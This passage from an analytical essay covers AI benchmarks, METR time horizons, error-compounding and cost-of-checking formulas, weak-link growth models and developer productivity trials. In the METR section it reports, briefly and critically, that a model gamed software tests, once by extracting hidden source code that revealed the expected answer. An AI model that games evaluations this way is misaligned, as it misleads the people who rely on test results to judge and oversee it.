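
The ratings may also partly explain the flat curve. Only one person rated each answer, and that person couldn't try it out. If raters sometimes accept bad answers or reject good ones at random, the success rates for easy and hard tasks move closer together and the curve looks flatter than it should. Mertens and colleagues doubt that such noise matters much. They also found that the typical estimate of task time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope.

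### Do the gains spread to new kinds of work?

The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. Its all-or-nothing standard can make steady improvement look sudden. A ring design with crude prongs fails just as an empty file does, and once a model gets the prongs right, the whole project counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents with one another, and those comparisons showed that the models were already improving steadily in 2025, when nearly every project still failed.

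The automation rate doesn't show which kinds of project account for the gain, but the examples from July suggest that AI models improved at more than sound editing and logos, which they already did well. Although the examples were still failures, floor plans had become more accurate, 3D models more detailed and animations smoother, all in fields where agents had recently produced childish work. Together with the broad gains on written tasks, this is fairly good evidence that AI is improving at many kinds of computer work, as long as someone has written a clear brief and collected the files.

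The automation rate is weaker evidence about how the progress spreads. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they appeared. The condition about overfitting matters because a laboratory could also raise its score by buying practice tasks for one field after another. The automation rate would look the same, but the biologist with her slides would gain little.

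A better test would use work specific to one workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from inside Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general ability. Epoch is a single research organisation with its own idea of good work, so the models may have fallen short because they lacked what its staff pick up on the job, or because its standard is high.

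## Reliability, task length and the cost of checking

When an AI system completes 41 percent of projects, someone still has to find and redo the other 59 percent. Employers would save a lot of trouble if they knew beforehand which tasks would fail. The best-known way to predict this is by how long a task takes people, on the theory that AI systems fail more often at longer tasks.

### METR's time horizon

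*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent makes about six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which predicted success is 50 percent. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this length describes how hard a task is. An agent that completes a two-hour task usually needs much less than two hours.

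The specialists have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would finish it faster.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

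METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find a model's limit, it needs tasks that the model often fails, and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Even the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Results near the limit also depend heavily on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical correction that had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

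GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated so often. METR (2026) reports that in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated such attempts, and METR doesn't trust any of these figures.

METR published its next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing figures from The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according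 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so "a week" is approximate.

### How errors compound

A longer task may be harder simply because more can go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent,

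P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it completes the task 90 percent of the time. Halving the error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent doubles the number of steps the agent can finish half the time, from 69 to 138. So if developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the time horizon grows exponentially.

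Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results. He used minutes of human working time instead of steps, and assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute:

S(t) = 2^(−t ÷ T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

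T₈₀ = T₅₀ × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could therefore do only tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

It does report 80% horizons, which provide a test of Ord's formula. These figures all come from METR's original set of tasks:

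| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Ord himself used the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered the difference within the margin of error. The formula does worse on GPT-5, whose horizons tdko (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. It also overestimates Opus 4.5's 80% horizon more than threefold. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. An employer who needed four successes out of five would hardly have noticed the improvement. This compares only two models, though, and METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over the years.

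### Why the formula missed

Success falls more gradually with task length than Ord's formula predicts. Opus 4.5 fails surprisingly often at short tasks given its 50% horizon, and the curve implies that it does better than predicted at very long ones. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For example, an agent might be most likely to go wrong at the start, when it has to work out what the instructions mean.

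But the curve would also fall gradually if tasks of the same length differed in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, which is 0.21 of the 50% horizon instead of 0.32. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but most of the early failures come from the hard tasks.

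METR's tasks seem to differ a lot in how reliably a model can complete them. Of those that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success at every task, it would succeed six times out of six at only one task in 64.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't establish that failure rates fall during a task, and tests for a fall using repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, success in both of two attempts at a one-hour task should be exactly as common as success in a single attempt at a two-hour task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the failure rate falls during a task, double successes should be rarer. Zhao didn't find clear evidence of this for any model. For the five strongest models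 in METR's older data, double successes were more common, which suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. In the newer data, that result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks on which METR had timed people.

Zhao's method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody has verified. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked it. The study is still a good reason to doubt that agents become more dependable as they work through a task. If reliability varies mainly from one task to another, an employer can benefit by choosing tasks that agents do reliably.

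The formula for compounding errors also leaves out self-correction. If an agent makes a mistake in a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of those mistakes, then

P(success) = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

If an agent makes mistakes in 1 percent of steps, fixing half of those mistakes raises its success rate on 100-step tasks from 37 to 61 percent, and fixing four fifths raises it to 82 percent. Tests and critic agents help because they reveal mistakes while the agent can still fix them.

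Ord thought people might be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. The people METR timed succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. If their failure rate had been constant, they would have succeeded at only 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20 percent. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25 percent, which seems to be a slip, since doubling a task's length should square the success rate.) He adds that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers could produce the same pattern.

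### Longer freelance projects aren't harder for AI

In other kinds of work, length may not predict failure. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken a human professional. In its July 2026 results, models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. They took only minutes to finish other work that would take a person hours, such as some digital art and coding.

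The models completed so few projects that chance could hide a small decline in success as projects get longer. But under the steeper decline METR found for software, a model that completed 24 percent of 3-hour projects would complete only 10 percent of 30-hour ones, and the Center saw no such drop. Longer projects could still be harder within a single field, such as 3D design, but the combined results might not show it if the fields with longer projects happen to suit AI better.

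This makes it risky to extend METR's trend to all work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will go from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. Even if that happens in software, a music publisher can't use the trend to predict when AI will be able to transcribe a score, because length isn't what makes transcription hard for AI.

METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at fields such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential growth at different levels. This is the best reason to think the trend matters outside software. A field with a horizon a hundredth as long as software's is only two years behind if its horizon also doubles every 3.6 months. But assuming the same doubling time is a big assumption for fields where laboratories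 can't score practice tasks automatically.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that progress on real work is slower. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own real-world tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's tasks rarely have penalties for mistakes and never involve working with others. He thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. That seems too strong, because the rise in METR's measured horizon from 4 minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years is good evidence of progress on self-contained software work, which some people are paid to do.

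### When handing over a task pays

An AI system doesn't need to succeed every time to save money. Let H be the cost of having a person do a task, A the cost of running the AI, C the cost of checking its result, and p the chance that the result is acceptable. If the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the task from scratch, the expected cost of using AI is

A + C + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H when

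A + C < p × H

Suppose a task costs $400 when a person does it, but $20 to run and $60 to check when an AI does it. These prices are illustrative, but the lower success rate is close to Claude Fable 5's on the Remote Labor Index.

| | p = 16% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Running and checking the AI | $80 | $80 |
| Expected cost of redoing failures | $336 | $80 |
| Total | $416 | $160 |
| Compared with $400 for a person | $16 more | $240 less |

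The AI breaks even at a success rate of 20%, because running it and checking its work together cost a fifth as much as the human. If checking cost $300 instead, the AI would need to succeed 80% of the time. The 50% horizon therefore has no special importance for an employer.

Choosing suitable tasks can make even the weaker system worth using. Suppose a firm has 100 of these tasks, and the AI would succeed at 16. If the firm hands over all 100, it loses $1,600. But if it knows from experience that the AI succeeds at 12 out of 20 tasks of one kind and at only 4 of the other 80, it can hand over just those 20. It then spends $1,600 on running and checking the AI and $3,200 on redoing the 8 failures. People would have charged $8,000 for the same 20 tasks, so the firm saves $3,200, even though the AI's average success rate across all 100 tasks is still 16 percent.

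Checking long tasks in stages also helps. If the $400 task has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it gets all ten right only 35 percent of the time. The expected cost is about $340 if a person checks only at the end. If the person checks each step and redoes it when necessary, and each step costs a tenth as much as the whole, the expected cost falls to $120. Not all work can be divided into steps that can be checked separately, and frequent interruptions make each check more expensive. The checker can also become the bottleneck, as has happened in software teams with long review queues.

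The biggest risk is a failure that the checker misses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. If a share m of failures gets past the checker and each of these causes damage D, handing over the task pays only when

A + C + (1 − p) × m × (D − H) < p × H

With an 80 percent success rate, if one failure in ten goes undetected and causes $20,000 of damage, the expected cost rises by $392, which is more than the $240 saving. A full comparison would also include the damage from people's mistakes.

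METR has tried to measure the break-even point directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

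### Whether agents fail predictably

Employers can more easily choose tasks for an AI agent and plan checks on its work if it behaves consistently and can tell when it has probably failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested both abilities in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did general research tasks and handled simulated customer-service requests. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

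They found that reliability had improved only slightly in two years, although the models had become much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all in the research tasks. Agents usually coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. In customer service, their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, though the newest models broke the rules much less often.

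The slow progress partly reflects how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability. For each task, they calculate

consistency = (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

and then average over all tasks. An agent that fails five times out of five scores a perfect 1. If a better model succeeds four times out of five, its consistency falls to 0.36, though it may now be worth paying for. So a flat consistency score doesn't mean that agents have become no more useful. It does mean that a customer who asks the same question twice may get different answers, which matters most when nobody checks them. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90 percent success rate may make a useful assistant but be unacceptable working alone.

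The newest models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than before. But if an agent reports 80 percent confidence in every answer and gets 80 percent of them right, its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Agents have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but they haven't improved noticeably on the research tasks, so a firm still has to check nearly all of that kind of work.

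## Why automating tasks speeds up whole jobs by less

Even an agent that never failed would speed up a job only as far as the rest of the job allowed. Suppose a job takes one week, and AI makes a share s of that week's work k times faster. The faster part now takes s ÷ k of a week and everything else still takes 1 − s, so

speed-up of the job = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If a bookkeeper spends half her week reconciling invoices and AI makes that ten times faster, her week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so she is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the AI were instant, she would still need half a week for everything else, so she could be at most twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

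| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI can help with only half of a job, making it another ten times faster at that half hardly speeds up the whole job. A bookkeeper, for example, gains far more from a system that can also chase late payers. Most of the possible gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks.

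AI can also create new slow work. If the bookkeeper spends a fifth of a week checking the reconciled invoices, her speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.33. If checking takes more than 45% of a week, she would be quicker without the AI.

The formula assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work, but she might start reconciling the accounts every day because it now takes so little time. Whether that makes her much more productive depends on how well extra reconciling can substitute for her other work. Economists have built models around this question.

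### One bad step can spoil the product

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, a product's value depends on the quality of every step, multiplied together. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal that failed in the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to AI in *O-Ring Automation*.

Suppose a report takes five steps, from collecting data to presenting the result, and people do each step at 60 percent of the ideal quality. If the qualities of the steps multiply, the report is worth 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, of a perfect one. If a machine does one step perfectly, the value rises to 13 percent, a gain of 5 points. Once machines do four steps perfectly, the same improvement to the fifth raises the value from 60 to 100 percent, a gain of 40 points.

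Gans and Goldfarb reject judging each task separately, because automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others. A firm may therefore automate nothing for years and then automate several tasks at once, even if the machines have been improving smoothly.

Automation also frees some of the worker's time, which Gans and Goldfarb assume she spends on her remaining tasks. She then does those tasks better, and because the qualities of the tasks multiply, her better work raises the value of the machine's work. Her pay can rise as a result. Indices that count how many of a job's tasks AI could do leave out this effect, so they overstate how many workers AI displaces. But the effect can protect a worker only while she still has tasks to do.

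Multiplying understates the value of some work that has one weak part. A podcast with one dull clip is still worth publishing. But the engagement ring in the Remote Labor Index had crude prongs, which made it useless to the client no matter how good the rest looked.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to economic growth. They ask what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Their answer is

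new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that the economy now spends on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is a "weak link" that can hold back the rest. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives a ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − s), the same as the bookkeeper's.

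Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely good software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. If machines took over all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rise by half if it is 0.5, and more than triple if it is 0.75.

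These figures assume that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the computer work stay idle. If they moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, that work would have 50 percent more resources, and output would rise by about 78 percent instead of 19. Many accountants wouldn't make good electricians, so the true figure is probably between the two.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation speeding up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. They run the model in two ways:

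- If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, yearly growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model has stopped describing anything real.

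Growth explodes only if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3 percent of them, growth eventually settles at the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year. In the slower simulation, the futures with and without full automation look the same for the first 75 years. So decades of modest growth wouldn't show that the sceptics were right about the technology's limits.

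I would be wrong to give the dates much weight, and Jones and Tonetti don't ask anyone to.

The researchers warn in their draft that the numbers may change. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT what share of each industry's tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic." If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the yearly lead of machines over people in American business could be as small as 0.1 percentage points, instead of 3.6. The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate.

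Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about weak links explains most of the gap between economists, who expect small effects for decades, and AI researchers, who expect large ones within years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an example of the second view, finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

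Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, computers can invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The two sides could accept every formula here and still disagree about how soon that will happen.

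### Trials with programmers

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is unusually good at it and software projects keep detailed records. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI. Dubach reports a sample of 16 developers and 246 real tasks. Tasks that allowed AI took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, although the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

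METR (2025) was much more confident that developers had misjudged AI's effect on their speed than it was in the slowdown itself, which it suspected might not hold more widely. This misjudgement is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers to estimate how much time AI saves them.

METR began a second trial that August with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less. The confidence intervals, −38 to +9 percent and −15 to +9 percent, both include zero.

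METR doesn't trust these results, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the likeliest to be missing:

- Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.
- Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it.
- One participant finished none of the tasks for which chance had ruled out AI.

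METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much larger, and reached about 20 percent using values deliberately chosen to favour a high speed-up.

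### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double productivity within a year. The chief chose to measure this by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review and adds to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

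He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to remove trends that affected everyone. Their preferred estimate from this comparison is a 46 percent increase. Two other methods put the average increase at 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

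The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours account for at most a fifth of the increase.

The bottleneck moved to code review. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent.

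The company got around the bottleneck by letting AI do much of the code review too. This solves the problem if the AI reviewers are good enough, but otherwise it only postpones repairs. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often than before, but that doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years.

### From written code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from code changes through to released software. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier. The table shows output about half a year after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software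 ready for people to use.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents a developer supervises | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 2.09 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.3 |

The combined column adds up the separate gains and, in every row but the last, includes agents that work unsupervised. The last row leaves them out because they can't publish a release themselves. The best-known comparison, a 180 percent rise in coding activity against a 30 percent rise in releases, therefore slightly overstates the drop. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145 percent, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

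Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. In the version that best fits their data, the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs (σ) is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If a stage depends equally on both and human effort stays the same, an unlimited supply of code raises the stage's output by only 26 percent.

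Other factors could explain some of the drop. AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the number of lines, and a release may now contain more improvements. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any. Either many of the extra apps aren't much good, or people haven't had time to find them.

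### Newer tools or different measures?

The results range from a 19 percent slowdown to a 17-fold increase in code, and much of that variation comes from what the researchers counted. Developers using supervised agents made 109 percent more commits but only 20 percent more releases. Both figures are for the same tools, so better models don't explain the difference.

Newer tools explain some of it. METR's ten returning developers went from being slower with AI to being faster on the same measure, although the selection problems make the size of the change uncertain. In Demirer and colleagues' data, supervised agents raised commits three times as much as autocomplete did. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models, rather than practice, caused the jump.

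He and his colleagues emphasise practice instead. In their data, output rises by about 12 percent when a developer adopts AI and keeps rising as she uses it more. But the models were improving during the same months. As a check, the researchers added a made-up model release in August 2025 to their analysis. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases, so their data can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models.

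The age of the software also matters. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. The smaller gain in older code fits METR's first trial, in which experienced developers worked on established projects.

### Books and customer support

Publishing resembles the app stores. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Writing is no longer as much of a bottleneck, but readers still have limited time.

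Results from customer support are more encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. A resolved problem is close to a finished product, so it is fairer to compare this gain with the 20 or 30 percent rise in software releases than with the larger figures for code.

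### Acemoglu's sum

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, extended this kind of reasoning to the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

productivity gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

This is the bookkeeper's formula for small changes. The time she needs for a week's work falls by s × (1 − 1 ÷ k), where s is the share of work affected and 1 − 1 ÷ k is the fraction of time saved on it. If the same work takes 1 percent less time, she is about 1 percent more productive.

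Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years. Those profitable tasks account for 4.6 percent of output. He estimated the saving on them by averaging the customer-support result with the result of a writing experiment, which was about 40 percent. The average was 27 percent of labour costs, or 14.4 percent of all costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over a decade.

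Jones and Tonetti note that Acemoglu's estimate works out to less than 0.1 percentage points a year. They also report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points, about ten times as much.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly change Acemoglu's estimate of a 27 percent saving. If hours stayed the same, 1.3 times as many releases means each took 23 percent less labour, and 1.46 times as many pull requests means each took 32 percent less. Acemoglu's estimate lies between the two. The 2026 figures leave out the cost of the AI, and they come from the field where AI is most advanced.

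The share of tasks has changed much more. Mertens and colleagues estimate that language models could help with 63 percent of tasks. The table uses that figure in Acemoglu's calculation. The 50 percent in the table's last two rows and the doubled saving in the last row are illustrative.

| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those handed over in ten years | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Points per year |
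|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| More tasks | 63% | 23% | 14.4% | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| More tasks, faster adoption | 63% | 50% | 14.4% | 4.5% | 0.4 |
| More tasks, faster adoption, double the saving | 63% | 50% | 28.8% | 9.0% | 0.9 |

A looser definition probably explains much of the jump from 20 to 63 percent. Mertens and colleagues included any task on which a model might save a tenth of the time, and they didn't weight the tasks by wages. Even so, Acemoglu's result now looks too low unless firms give AI very little of the work it can do. A gain of several tenths of a percentage point a year seems more plausible, even without better models.

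The sum also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so an AI system that helped to discover a drug would add nothing to it until someone sold the drug. It doesn't include the effect of AI speeding up research in general, which produces the explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation.

### Why the national statistics can't settle it

American output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late 1940s. It grew by close to 3 percent a year in the decade after 1995, as firms learned to use computers and the internet, and then by about half that rate until 2019. An extra 0.9 points a year from AI would be comparable to much of the speedup after 1995, while an extra 0.2 would be almost unnoticeable.

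The main difficulty is that productivity growth varies widely from year to year. It rose sharply in 2020, when the pandemic shut down many low-paid service jobs, and output per hour fell in 2022. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, it would take more than 50 years of data to distinguish a lasting increase of 0.4 points from chance, and about 11 years for an increase of 0.9 points. Economists can detect a change sooner by accounting for recessions and other known influences, but a few good quarters since ChatGPT's release are weak evidence of a lasting increase.

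Even a clear increase wouldn't show what caused it. Building data centres raises measured output whether or not anyone finds the models useful. Changes in the mix of workers, or in how hard firms use their existing equipment, also affect the figure, and there is no American economy without AI to compare it with.

The statistics can miss real gains too. When Bateman used ChatGPT to think through his taxes, he got value that hardly appears in GDP. When firms spend months reorganising work around AI, they use paid hours now for output that comes later. Bateman and colleagues point out that the computers firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when combined with new skills and reorganised work. Output per hour could therefore look worse for a while at the firms that will eventually gain most.

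## Whether slow adoption reflects missing ability or slow change in firms

Tests suggest that AI can do much more office work than firms now give it. People who trust the tests usually attribute this gap to slow diffusion, meaning that firms take time to adopt a technology and reorganise to use it. Patel calls this explanation "cope", a comforting excuse for models that can't do the work.

A model of the American economy to 2030 by Korinek, Jones and economists at Anthropic keeps the two explanations apart, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). It has separate numbers for what AI can do and for how often people use it. If all tasks were the same size,

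share of work involving AI = share of tasks AI can do × share of cases in which people use it

In the mildest scenario, AI can do a fifth of tasks and is used for them a fifth of the time, so it is involved in 4 percent of work, and GDP ends up 1.6 percent higher than it would without AI. But AI would also be involved in 4 percent of work if it could do 5 percent of tasks and was used for them 80 percent of the time, or if it could do 80 percent of tasks and was used for them 5 percent of the time. Low use alone therefore doesn't show whether AI can do few tasks or is rarely used for the tasks it can do.

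### Three views of diffusion

Patel cites Steven Byrnes, who argues that AGI could fit into an economy immediately, the same way skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants do. Patel thinks AI should be even easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could avoid the risk of a bad hire by copying a model that had already done the job well.

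The comparison gives good reason to think that a truly human-like AI would spread quickly, at least where the law allowed it. A surgeon who trained abroad, however skilled, usually has to repeat years of training before she can practise in America. The comparison shows less about present models, because they can't take over a whole job as an immigrant can. An immigrant bookkeeper can replace a departing one without the firm changing anything. If an AI reconciles invoices well but can't be trusted to chase late payers, the firm has to split the job, write down what the bookkeeper knew and decide who checks the results. Missing ability is therefore one reason firms have to reorganise, which takes time.

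Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think firms, laws and safety checks will determine how quickly AI is adopted, however good the models get. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), Narayanan describes four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, users learn to fit the products into their work, and finally, and most slowly, business models, laws and norms adapt. He expected 2027 to look more or less like 2025, with larger changes over decades.

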